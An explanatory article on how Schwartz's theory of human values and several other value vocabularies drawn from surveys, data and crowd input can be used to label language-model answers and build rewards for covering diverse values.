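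Schwartz's circle of values has two broad conflicts. Openness to change (new ideas and experiences) is opposite conservation (order, restraint and keeping things as they are), and self-enhancement (one's own success and status) is opposite self-transcendence (the welfare of others). Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere experience both conflicts and that narrower ones, such as tradition against hedonism, are near-universal. Hedonism is on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement because pleasure is both exciting and self-centred.

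The borders between the ten values are partly a matter of convenience, because neighbouring values blend into each other like colours on a colour wheel. In his first full account of the theory, Schwartz (1992) wrote that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) followed up on that remark by dividing the same circle into 19 narrower values.

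| Higher-order group | Ten original values | 19 refined values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | **Self-direction:** independent thought and action | Thought (one's own ideas and abilities); action (one's own choices) |
| | **Stimulation:** excitement, novelty and challenge | Stimulation |
| *Between openness to change and self-enhancement* | **Hedonism:** pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | **Achievement:** success by society's standards | Achievement |
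| | **Power:** status, and control over people and resources | Dominance (over people); resources (material and social) |
| *Between self-enhancement and conservation* | No separate value | Face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | **Security:** safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
| | **Tradition:** respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition |
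| | **Conformity:** not upsetting others or breaking social norms | Rules (laws and duties); interpersonal (not upsetting people) |
| *Between conservation and self-transcendence* | No separate value | Humility (one's small place in the larger scheme) |
| Self-transcendence | **Benevolence:** welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| | **Universalism:** welfare of all people and of nature | Concern (equality and justice); nature; tolerance |

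Face and humility are awkward to convert back into the original ten values. The original theory treated face as part of power, and the original surveys scored humility as part of tradition. The 2012 data suggested grouping face with security and humility with conformity. When Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) computed scores for the ten values, they left both out. A developer who labels answers with the 19 values and reports results for the ten has to decide where these two belong, and should report that choice.

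The finer version can separate concerns that the ten values combine. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared about societal security were much more likely to expect bad consequences from immigration, while caring about personal security did not predict this expectation.

### How well the theory fits people

The first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 56 items, such as "wealth", "social justice" and "honouring parents and elders"; some versions have 57. These items are usually the finest division of Schwartz's values. Respondents rate each one as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Fifty-two items represent the ten values, and the other four test for a possible eleventh, spirituality. Broader values have more items, so universalism has eight and hedonism has two.

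Researchers test the circle with multidimensional scaling, a method that draws a map from people's ratings. Two items land close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. If the theory is right, the items for each value should form their own region, and the regions should follow each other in the predicted order. Schwartz reported on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Most were schoolteachers or university students, and he noted that the test covered only contemporary literate cultures. By 2012, the researchers had maps from 344 samples in 83 countries, which they searched for signs of narrower values.

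Adolescents and people with less education had difficulty rating abstract nouns. Schwartz therefore designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people and rate how much each person is like them. One portrait describes someone who thinks everyone in the world should be treated equally. The questionnaire never mentions values, which helps respondents who have never put theirs into words.

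Schwartz and colleagues wrote a new set of portraits for the 19 values and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries, nearly two thirds of them students. On average, 17.8 of the 19 values formed distinct regions in each of the 15 samples. The statistical model that assigned each item to one value fitted less well at first, and the researchers dropped nine of the 57 items and moved another to a different value. The moved item describes a person who is loyal to those close to them. They had written it to measure dependability, but in respondents' answers it grouped with caring. People labelling text will also have trouble telling these two values apart.

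The theory also had two values in the wrong order on the circle. The researchers had expected universalism to be next to self-direction and benevolence to be closer to the conservation values. These positions were reversed in all 15 samples, except that tolerance stayed next to self-direction in three of them.

Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of the 19 values so far, using the final 57-item questionnaire in 32 language versions with 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. With every group weighted equally, the combined data reproduced the predicted order of all 19 values around the circle exactly. That order already included a correction to the theory, which swapped the positions of benevolence and universalism, but the match is still good evidence because the data were new.

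The match was weaker within individual groups. The researchers compared each group's map with the combined one along its two dimensions. All 49 groups matched acceptably on the first dimension and 40 on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. Among the three self-enhancement values, the initial model separated achievement from the two kinds of power acceptably in only 22 groups, and it tended to do worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who struggle to get by may have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest.

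Some values were hard to measure reliably. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people answer the items for a value consistently, averaged 0.84 for the four higher-order groups of values and 0.70 for the 19 individual values. It was only 0.47 for humility, which reached the modest threshold of 0.60 in four of the 49 groups of respondents, while personal security reached it in 16. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, for whom the Chinese version measured the 19 values and the four higher-order groups consistently.

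Shorter questionnaires distinguish fewer values. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes several studies that could separate only seven values using the European Social Survey's 21 items. The same studies did not find scalar invariance, where people in different countries who care equally about a value also give it the same ratings. Schwartz and Cieciuch did not find it either. If Poles score higher than Peruvians on tradition, they may care more about it or just use the scale differently. Researchers can compare which values rank highest within each country, but the gap between two countries' averages may be meaningless.

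### Why developers use it

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, write that Schwartz's theory appeals to language researchers because it lists values in detail and describes which ones are compatible and which conflict. A list of 10 or 19 short definitions fits easily into the instructions for a judge model or a human annotator. A reviewer can then check the labels against the same definitions, which is much harder with a reward model trained on preferences.

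Developers can also use the circle to look for what an answer may have left out. Suppose an answer on car-free streets mentions cleaner air and fewer crashes. Those reasons express universalism and security, which lie opposite power and self-direction respectively. A developer would then check whether the answer also mentions people's freedom to choose how they travel. This doesn't work when both sides appeal to the same value, as they can on gun licensing.

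Using the circle as a strict rule seems to work less well. Yeste and Rosso tested programs that first assigned each sentence to a broad group of values and then looked only for values in that group. This did not consistently improve detection, because a mistake in the first step hid values that the second step might have found.

Schwartz's values also come with survey data. His list is the most widely used in cross-cultural research, judging by the review *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, which found 34 articles using his instruments. A developer who wants a model to reflect a particular population's priorities can start from measurements of real people instead of guessing.

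### What the theory was not built for

Schwartz's surveys measure how important a goal is in someone's own life. They don't measure what that person thinks a good answer to a question should contain, which can be very different. Someone who asks how to comfort a grieving friend needs advice that expresses benevolence and perhaps tradition, but a reward for covering all ten values would encourage the model to add something about status and excitement. Counting only the values relevant to the prompt avoids this, but Schwartz's theory includes no rule for deciding which values are relevant.

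The average importance people give a value also doesn't determine whether an answer should consider it. In data from 49 groups, caring for close others scored highest, with a median of 0.79 points above people's own average rating, and dominance over people scored lowest, at 1.40 points below it. An answer about a workplace dispute can still need to consider who has authority over whom. The number of survey items for each value doesn't reflect its moral weight either. Universalism has four times as many items as hedonism because it is a broader idea.

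Schwartz claims that a person usually can't pursue opposite values in the same action. But an answer can explain why one neighbour wants stability and another wants change without pursuing either value or contradicting itself. A developer should therefore not treat opposing values in one answer as a sign of incoherence, since on contested questions the reward is often meant to encourage them.

The theory also doesn't settle which of two conflicting values should take priority. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) treat opposing values as equally desirable and argue that either may suit a given user and situation. Self-direction may matter most to an adult moving out of a strict family home, and security to someone with three children to feed who is thinking of leaving a steady job.

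Some everyday concerns fit Schwartz's definitions badly. A shopkeeper who fears that a car-free street will reduce his sales is worried about money, and the closest values are personal security and the form of power that involves controlling resources. Labelling his concern as power makes it sound like a desire for wealth, when he may only be trying to pay the rent.

### Whether the circle holds in language models

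If models organised values as people do, training a model to express one value might also affect that value's neighbours and opposites in predictable ways. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* using activation steering. A model represents text internally as lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can shift these in a chosen direction, called a steering vector, to make the model express more of some trait.

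The researchers assembled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a particular value and an answer that is neutral about it. They used 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity, and drew 200 examples for each. They then computed a steering vector for each value and measured how similar the vectors were. They compared these similarities with those predicted by an idealised circle with the values spaced 18 degrees apart, which are 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for exact opposites.

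The main results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, are rank correlations between predicted and measured similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the 190 pairs of values by measured similarity gives exactly the order the circle predicts.

| How the researchers obtained the directions | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 |
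| Four methods based on differences between activations | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| Three methods that optimise the model's output directly | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

The circle is only roughly visible in the base model, and even the best result leaves most of the variation in similarity unexplained. The reported p-value for that result, below 10⁻¹³, overstates its certainty. The p-value matches a calculation that treats the 190 pairs as independent, although each vector appears in 19 of them. The comparison also assumes equal spacing, while Schwartz and Cieciuch say the theory predicts only the order of the values. A model with uneven gaps could therefore score lower despite having the right order.

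Overlapping labels could have produced some of the pattern, since an argument that expresses benevolence often expresses universalism too. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on examples that mostly had a single label. The correlations fell, but the methods based on activation differences still did better than the others. The same was true with paraphrased text and with new examples.

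Larger models within the Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3 families matched the circle more closely, but general ability is a poor predictor of this match across families. With one common method, Gemma-4-31B scored 0.38, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.41.

The study's findings on side effects are the most relevant to reward design. With the methods that reflected the circle, steering towards one value tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. The methods that optimised output directly were about as good at producing the target value, but their effects on other values were less predictable. Reinforcement learning also optimises output, and it usually starts from an instruction-tuned model, where the circular structure is weaker. The study did not test reinforcement learning, but it gives developers little reason to expect that rewarding security will also strengthen conformity.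 Measuring every value on the list before and after training is safer.

#### Value conflicts in ten models

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took the circle as given and used it to construct dilemmas. They chose 12 pairs of opposing values, wrote a public, a professional and a personal scenario for each pair, and expanded these into 1,440 questions. One scenario sets power against universalism by describing a country that plans a huge infrastructure project, which will give it regional dominance but ruin the ecosystem downstream. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered these questions and a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. GPT-4o then rated from 1 to 6 how strongly each answer expressed a value. Its ratings agreed with those of three human annotators about as well as the annotators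 agreed with each other.

The models prioritized different values in the dilemmas than in their questionnaire answers. Relative to the other values, tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points and benevolence by 0.64, and both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 and universalism by 0.53. When the researchers demanded an immediate choice under high stakes, security rose in every model and hedonism fell in every model. A developer who gives a model a values questionnaire will therefore learn little about which values the model expresses when it answers real questions.

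These shifts do not follow the circle very neatly. Tradition and conformity belong to one group, and benevolence and universalism to another, yet in each pair one value rose and the other fell. Schwartz's circle describes differences between people rather than changes from one situation to another, so this doesn't refute it. But it is a reason not to use one value in a group as a stand-in for the rest.

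The models readily adopted other priorities when asked. Zhang and colleagues asked them to argue for one side, to argue for the other or to answer without a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value was strongest when the role favoured it, weakest when the role opposed it and in between when there was no role. But expressing a value did not always mean approving of it. Even when asked to evaluate power and conformity positively, the models on average remained slightly critical of both. When asked to criticise self-direction and universalism, they still defended both. A coverage reward that credits any mention of power could therefore reward answers that mention it only to condemn it.

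Liscio and colleagues found a similar leaning in ten-turn conversations. Without steering, three models favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security, although two of them favoured universalism only slightly. When the researchers steered a model towards one value and a simulated user argued for the opposite one, the value the model already favoured usually prevailed. A coverage reward would probably have to push models most towards conservation and self-enhancement, the groups that include security and power.

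### Objections and replies

#### Are the values universal?

Papers on language models sometimes claim more for the theory than the surveys support. Abootorabi and colleagues call the circle culturally universal and use it as ground truth, and Zhang and colleagues consider the theory universally applicable to models trained on text from many cultures. The survey evidence is strong for a psychological theory, but the circle fits some groups poorly, and people in many places don't clearly distinguish some of the values. The evidence also comes largely from convenience samples. Even if the circle held for everyone, it might not describe the arguments people write online, which the models learned from.

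Critics have also questioned the ten categories. *Toward refining the theory of basic human values* (2012) acknowledges that some of the ten values have low reliability and that statistical tests often can't clearly separate neighbours such as power and achievement. A working paper, *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, proposed narrower categories to reduce this overlap, including separate ones for achieving goals and achieving recognition. Schwartz replies that fuzzy borders are to be expected if values form a continuum, and the 19-value version was partly an attempt to draw better ones. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't settle whether a program should label an answer as achievement, power or both. Each label adds to the reward, so an arbitrary border can change the score.

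#### Do questionnaires tell us about texts?

People who rate their own values may want to look good. The portrait questionnaire partly allows for this by offering four degrees of similarity and only two of dissimilarity, because most people are reluctant to call any value unimportant. Researchers also subtract each person's average rating to correct for those who rate everything highly. Neither step shows that a sentence labelled "benevolence" expresses what the questionnaire measures under that name. Evidence from questionnaires also can't show whether annotators and models can apply the definitions consistently to text.

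#### What is missing from the list?

To guard against gaps, Schwartz encouraged his collaborators to add values from their own cultures that they thought the survey lacked. He reported that virtually every item on lists from other cultures fitted one of his ten categories. He was less sure about spirituality (the search for meaning and inner harmony). It met his definition of a value, but he doubted that it followed from the three basic requirements and left it out of the ten. That may be a sound decision for a theory of what all people share, but it is a serious omission for a model answering someone who has just learned that they are dying.

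Health is also hard to classify. The Schwartz Value Survey counted it as part of security, but in 45 percent of 255 samples the item was placed far from the other security items. Schwartz and colleagues concluded that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures. A developer whose model answers many medical questions would want to know whether a mention of health counts as security or isn't counted as a value at all.

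Honour is harder to place among Schwartz's values. Face covers the wish to avoid humiliation and tradition covers family customs, but neither quite describes a man who feels bound to repay his dead father's debts, since he may be protecting his family's name even when nobody is watching. The cross-cultural review treats filial piety, the duty to respect and care for one's parents, as a relevant part of values alongside Schwartz's model, and found 13 articles that measured it. Schwartz would divide filial piety between conformity, tradition and benevolence, so an answer could receive credit for all three without mentioning duty to one's parents.

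Karma is a belief about how the world works, namely that good and bad actions return to the person who does them, so it isn't a value in Schwartz's sense. Psychologists usually measure such beliefs separately. But leaving karma out is still a problem for developers. A Hindu user who asks whether to forgive a brother who cheated her may care a great deal about karma, and a detector with Schwartz's labels would record benevolence or tradition, if anything. Developers can add labels for such cases, or build a list from what people write and say.

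## Using vocabularies drawn from data and from people

### Adding entries to Schwartz's list

The simplest way to fill the gaps in Schwartz's list is to add to it. Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, combined five sources into a list of 31 entries:

- Schwartz's ten values.
- Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, among them power distance and individualism.
- Seven entries from moral theory: commonsense morality, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties), utilitarianism (which judges them by total welfare), justice, virtue ethics, Confucianism and ubuntu, a southern African ethic of shared humanity.
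- Four entries from AI safety: fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness.
- Four entries from research on non-Western morality: face, karma, honour and spirituality.

VISPA uses the list without retraining the language model. For each prompt, a classifier scores the relevance of all 31 entries and keeps the top six. An open model writes a comment for each of the six, using activation steering to bring out that value, and a second model combines the comments into one answer. A developer could use the same selection step to decide which values a reward should count for a given prompt.

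The selection step largely determines whether the additions have any effect. In the Overton tests, harmfulness was among the top six on 66 percent of prompts and commonsense morality on 53 percent. Karma reached the top six on 15 percent, honour on 9 percent and spirituality on 2 percent, while face and ubuntu did so on fewer than 1 percent. The low figure for face may be correct, since many prompts have nothing to do with it, or the classifier may fail to connect the English word "face" with situations described in other words. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. A developer who adds karma should write some prompts where it plainly matters and check that the classifier selects it.

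One of the paper's examples shows how selection can go wrong. The prompt is about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, and the reference answer lists protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. The classifier selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. None of these refers directly to property or the environment.

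Zheng and colleagues also compared their six selected entries with Schwartz's ten. With the selected six, Overton coverage rose in four of six models and fell in two. The average gain was about a third of a percentage point, which is small for tripling the list, although the selected set needed six comments instead of ten. Six entries chosen at random did worse than Schwartz's ten in every model.

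The list would also need editing before it could serve as a reward. Toxicity and harmfulness are faults in an answer, utilitarianism is a theory about how to weigh values, and power distance describes how far a society accepts hierarchy. A reward that counted all 31 items equally would give credit for a toxic sentence. Fairness and justice overlap so much that one argument could earn credit for both.

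Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, looked for common ground between theories instead of combining their lists. They pooled texts labelled under Schwartz's theory, moral foundations theory (which covers moral concerns such as fairness), and lists of duties and rights. They grouped the texts by meaning and had a language model summarise each group. This produced 274 shared reference points, such as "helping others" and "restricting individual freedom". Using these could reduce double counting, but the researchers discarded groups with few texts, where uncommon concerns would probably be.

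### Writing a list for each situation

A list written for one situation can be much more specific than one meant for every situation. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 entries for 31,000 situations. The researchers started with 1.3 million situations that people had typed into the public demo of Delphi, a model that made moral judgements. They filtered out irrelevant and badly formed ones and reduced toxic and sexual content to 5 percent of the total. For each remaining situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values (goods or ideals people pursue), rights (claims people have on others) and duties (obligations people owe). It explained each entry and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it or able to do either.

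Honesty, for example, is labeled as opposing a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, and the friend's well-being as supporting it. A plain list of values doesn't show which viewpoint each value supports, and these labels mostly fill that gap. They help less when one value supports both sides. On gun licensing, security would be labeled "either", and the developer would still have to split it into two entries to check that an answer gives both security arguments.

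Each situation in the dataset has about seven entries on average. The dataset contains 4,200 distinct values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties, many of them close in meaning. For a driver who honks ten times after another car cuts him off, a model trained on the data lists both courtesy and respect for others. Whether one sentence about politeness covers both depends on how the developer matches text to entries. Results are also hard to compare across prompts, because each prompt has its own list.

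Sorensen and colleagues had people review a tenth of the data. All three reviewers approved 91 percent of the entries and 87 percent of the support-or-oppose labels. When asked to add anything missing, reviewers made a suggestion 0.35 percent of the time. That is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because it is much easier to approve a plausible list than to notice a gap in it. A second study, with 613 people in the United States recruited to include marginalised groups, found no statistically significant differences between groups in how they judged the entries. This doesn't rule out differences too small for the study to detect, or larger ones in other countries.

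A comparison with an independent list is more convincing. The researchers extracted 41 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found matches in ValuePrism for 97.5 percent of them. However, GPT-4 had almost certainly seen the declaration in training, and no comparable document exists for values.

The team also trained a smaller model, Kaleido, to write entries for new situations, so a developer isn't limited to the original 31,000. When people compared its lists with GPT-4's, they preferred Kaleido's coverage 65 percent of the time for a version that gave about eight entries per situation, and 86 percent of the time for one that gave about eleven. Longer lists seem more complete to people, so these judgments are a poor guide to when a reference set is long enough.

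Kaleido also scores how relevant an entry is, but its scores correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who found the entry relevant. It had learned to predict whether GPT-4 would list an entry. A reward that used these scores to build its reference set could penalise an answer for leaving out a consideration that few people care about.

### Mining values from conversations

Another approach starts with real conversations and identifies which values come up. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Values in the Wild*, using 700,000 conversations between users and the company's Claude models from one week in February 2025. They define a value as any normative consideration that influences an answer, which is broader than Schwartz's definition.

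They built the list in four steps:

1. A model removed conversations that needed mostly factual answers, which left 308,210.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each remaining conversation and described the values in the assistant's messages in labels of one to four words. If a user complained of a mismatched role at work and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency".
3. To protect privacy, the system dropped labels that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This left 3,307 distinct labels.
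4. A program converted each label into numbers that represent its meaning and grouped similar labels. A language model named the groups, merged duplicates and assigned each label to a group. The program then grouped the groups in the same way, and the researchers edited the names by hand.

Each level should be the same fraction q of the size of the level below it:

$$q=\sqrt[L-1]{T/B}$$

Here B is the number of labels at the start, T the number of groups wanted at the top and L the number of levels, counting the labels themselves as one. The researchers chose five top groups and four levels, so q is about 11.5 percent. That gives targets of roughly 380, 44 and 5 groups at the three levels above the labels. The published hierarchy has 266, 26 and 5, presumably because merging duplicates removed some groups. Because the researchers chose the number of top groups, the hierarchy isn't evidence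 that there are five basic kinds of value.

| Top-level group | Share of value expressions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Quality, efficiency and getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic and careful analysis |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community and respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security and preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy and self-expression |

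More than half of the expressions are practical or epistemic, and five labels (helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness) make up nearly 24 percent of all occurrences. These labels are poor targets for a coverage reward because an answer that argues only for car-free streets can be clear, thorough, professional and transparent while ignoring everyone who needs a car. A developer could limit the reward to the social, protective and personal groups, but would still have to remove labels such as "dominance" and "sexual exploitation", which were rare and which the researchers used to find possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards.

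The list has entries that Schwartz's lacks, such as a separate label for filial piety. It also separates a patient's autonomy from a team's or a learner's, which might help a developer with many medical prompts. Reviewers judged the extracted values accurate in 98.8 percent of 80 conversations, though the researchers did not test how well the reviewers agreed.

#### From thousands of labels to four axes

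For a follow-up, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), researchers merged the 3,307 labels by hand into 339 broader values. Claude then marked each value as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations, split evenly between three models and 20 languages. The Decoder, a technology news site, dates the conversations to two weeks in May 2026. The researchers then used a statistical method to find values that tend to occur together and summarised the pattern in four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

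The axes are better suited to monitoring than to reward. They capture only 15 percent of the variation between conversations, so you can't tell much from an answer's position on all four about which of the 339 values it contains. A value that Claude expresses in every conversation, or in none, can't affect any axis, because the axes depend on values that vary. Moving an answer towards warmth also usually moves it away from rigour, whereas a coverage reward would give credit for both.

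Developers can use the axes to monitor for changes they did not intend. Anthropic found that Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigour in English and Russian, even after controlling for the task, the topic and the user's own values. A developer who trains for coverage on English prompts could use the same measurements to see how the training affects responses in Hindi. The differences between models were small, with no model's average more than about a quarter of a standard deviation from the overall mean.

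### What a mined list leaves out

A list mined from Claude's answers contains only values that Claude has expressed, and dropping the rarest labels for privacy narrows it further. If Claude never brings up karma, the list won't include it, and an answer won't be penalized for ignoring it. A reward based on the list could still improve coverage within each answer, because an average conversation contained only four of the 3,307 labels. But it could not teach the model to raise a concern that it never raises now.

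Some of the users' values enter the list through Claude's replies. The same label appeared for both the user and Claude in 20.1 percent of conversations where Claude supported a value the user expressed, but in only 1.2 percent of those where Claude strongly resisted it. Values that Claude argues against are therefore the least likely to enter the list this way. That is desirable for "rule-breaking", which users often express when they want harmful content, but less so if the model resists a legitimate minority view.

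Huang and colleagues give an example from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A user insisted that Islamic law forbids currency trading, and the assistant replied that scholars disagree. The extraction program labelled the user's values as religious conviction and adherence to Islamic law, and the assistant's as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. A list of values drawn only from the assistant's replies would miss the user's religious conviction.

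The study also produced a separate list of 2,483 values from users' messages. A developer could search it for values with no counterpart in Claude's list, as an easy first test for omissions. This would miss many values, because the researchers recorded only those that users stated explicitly, and 54.9 percent of conversations had none.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller test by applying the same clustering method to dilemmas people posted on Reddit. The 5,728 posts came from four advice forums, and each described a choice between two options. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. When a woman was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, for example, it labelled moving "fulfilment" and staying "stability". The labelling produced 2,288 distinct values, which the researchers grouped into 175, then 33, then 4.

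The four top groups are exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They closely match Schwartz's four higher-order groups. None resembles the epistemic group prominent in Claude's answers, so the source of the text seems to affect the list a great deal. The match with Schwartz is not fully independent, because the researchers asked for four groups, and GPT-4o, which named them, had probably been trained on text about Schwartz's theory.

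When Chen and colleagues asked three models to choose between the options, all three chose benevolence and connection least often. A developer who ranked values by how often these models favour them would give the least weight to a group that matters a lot to people asking for advice about friends and partners. (Zhang and colleagues found that benevolence became more prominent in dilemmas, but they compared written answers with questionnaire responses and did not count which option won.)

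Surveys can provide another outside check. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) compared Claude's answers to 55 World Values Survey items with data from 90 countries. Claude's values were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries. A list mined from Claude can't reveal such a leaning, because it doesn't record what people elsewhere would have said.

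The worry about circularity is therefore justified for any list drawn only from the model's own answers. Mining human writing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a model still determines what counts as a value, and people who post on Reddit are not representative of humanity.

### Asking people what an answer should contain

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked people what a good answer should contain, which Schwartz's surveys did not do. The team at OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed each up to 20 invented prompts on contested matters. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

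Language models removed unclear and irrelevant criteria, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. OpenAI released the data in two versions. CoVal-full includes all the remaining criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. For CoVal-core, a language model and human reviewers reworded every criterion as something to do, merged duplicates and kept up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that don't conflict.

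#### What pruning removes

One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. The full version has criteria for sticking to economics without moral or religious commentary, for giving the Islamic context that explains why people accept the practice, and for covering the drawbacks for women. The core version keeps a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, the last perhaps because nobody had a reason to object to them. It drops the criteria for including Islamic context and for avoiding moral or religious commentary.

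In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued. Some participants wanted a clear moral objection and others wanted a tone that doesn't scold, but the core version includes neither. But pruning doesn't always favour one-sided answers. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the core version still requires thorough arguments for and against, because many participants wanted balance.

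Some pruning is unavoidable, since no answer can both include religious commentary and leave it out. Conflicting positions don't need pruning, because one answer can report that some people defend polygyny for economic reasons and that others condemn what it does to women. A developer who wants Overton pluralism should keep these positions and remove only conflicts over how to write the answer.

Keeping every criterion doesn't protect minorities if the score averages their ratings. CoVal-full scores an answer y as follows:

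$$S(y)=\frac{\sum_j s_j(y)\,\bar r_j\,n_j^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable total}}$$

Here s_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, r̄_j is the criterion's average rating and n_j is the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 8 adds 8 points to the numerator, and so does one that 16 people rated 4 on average. But if eight people rate a criterion 9 and eight others rate it −9, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect, just as if all 16 had been indifferent to it.

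#### Whether the shorter version loses anything

In the researchers' main test, pruning barely changed how well the scores matched people's rankings. They had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts, then compared each version's scores with the combined ranking. CoVal-full put 75 percent of answer pairs in the same order as the combined ranking, and CoVal-core, the pruned version, 76 percent.

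This test can't detect a loss of pluralism, because combining the rankings had already averaged out the disagreements. It also compared only the crowd's earlier favourite answer to each prompt and two rewrites of it, so it was unlikely to include an answer that only a minority would prefer. In the original study, the four answers came from deliberately different points of view, and CoVal-full did slightly better, at 61 percent against 58, but the people who ranked those answers had also written and rated the criteria.

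Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants. They also warn that training on the score could produce long, checklist-like answers that meet each criterion only superficially. Each new prompt needs new criteria, which adds to the cost. Many criteria, such as citing statistics, describe good writing rather than a value, so an answer could meet all of them without covering many values.

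### Choosing a vocabulary

For a general assistant, it seems best to build the reward from entries written for each prompt and to keep a fixed list, such as Schwartz's, for tracking results across topics. A model can draft the entries, but people with a stake in the question should write down their own concerns before they see the draft, since reviewers rarely notice what a list lacks. Opinion clusters, which group people by how they vote on statements, can help identify whom to ask.

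| Vocabulary | Size | Source of the entries | Most useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's values | 10 or 19 | Psychological theory, tested with surveys | Comparing results across topics | Omits concerns such as karma |
| VISPA's list | 31 | Five research traditions | Prompts that involve honour, face or moral theory | Mixes values with theories and faults; rarely selects some additions |
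| ValuePrism | About 7 entries per situation | GPT-4, with human review | Rewards that depend on which side a value supports | Near-duplicates, and gaps that reviewers may miss |
| Labels from Claude's answers | 3,307 in four levels | One company's models | Monitoring a model in use | Excludes values the models never express |
| Labels from Reddit dilemmas | 2,288 in four levels | People's posts, labelled by GPT-4o | Personal and career advice | Four forums, and only one value per option |
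| CoVal-full | About 15 criteria per prompt | About 1,000 people | Studying disagreement about answers | Conflicting criteria; averaging hides disputes |
| CoVal-core | Up to 4 criteria per prompt | The same people, after pruning | Answers that most participants would accept | Drops some minority requests |

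## Labelling the values in a response

The value detector determines which values a response gets credit for, so its mistakes become part of the reward. If it labels every mention of the police as security, training will produce more mentions of the police. A developer can build the detector by training a classifier on labelled text, giving a judge model a list of definitions, or comparing the response with a short statement of each value.

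### The ValueEval data

The standard test for Schwartz detectors is ValueEval, a series of competitions in which teams build programs that find values in text. The 2023 edition used arguments. In the 2024 edition, teams identify which of Schwartz's 19 refined values appear in each sentence of news articles and party manifestos. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) describes the 2024 dataset, which has 2,648 documents and 74,231 sentences in nine languages, with machine translations into English. A sentence about underwater noise harming marine animals counts as universalism: nature. A statement that an apprenticeship shouldn't rule out university counts as both achievement and self-direction: action.

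The 66 annotators also recorded whether a text presents a value as fulfilled ("attained") or held back ("constrained"). "The new lights have made the square safe" would be attained security, and "Nobody dares to cross the square after dark" would be constrained security. Both writers want safety, so the labels don't show whether a writer approves of the value. The official scoring merges the two labels, which also makes sense for a coverage reward, because a driver who complains that a car-free street takes away her freedom expresses self-direction just as much as someone who celebrates that freedom.

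These labels are an imperfect standard for judging detectors. Curators kept only the dominant values in each sentence, so the scoring penalises a detector for finding a genuine but secondary one. About half the sentences have no value label, and only 6 percent have more than one. Before the curators' review, agreement between annotators was 0.486 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The teams for different languages also seem to have labelled differently, since 30 percent of French and English sentences have a value label, compared with 86 percent of Hebrew ones.

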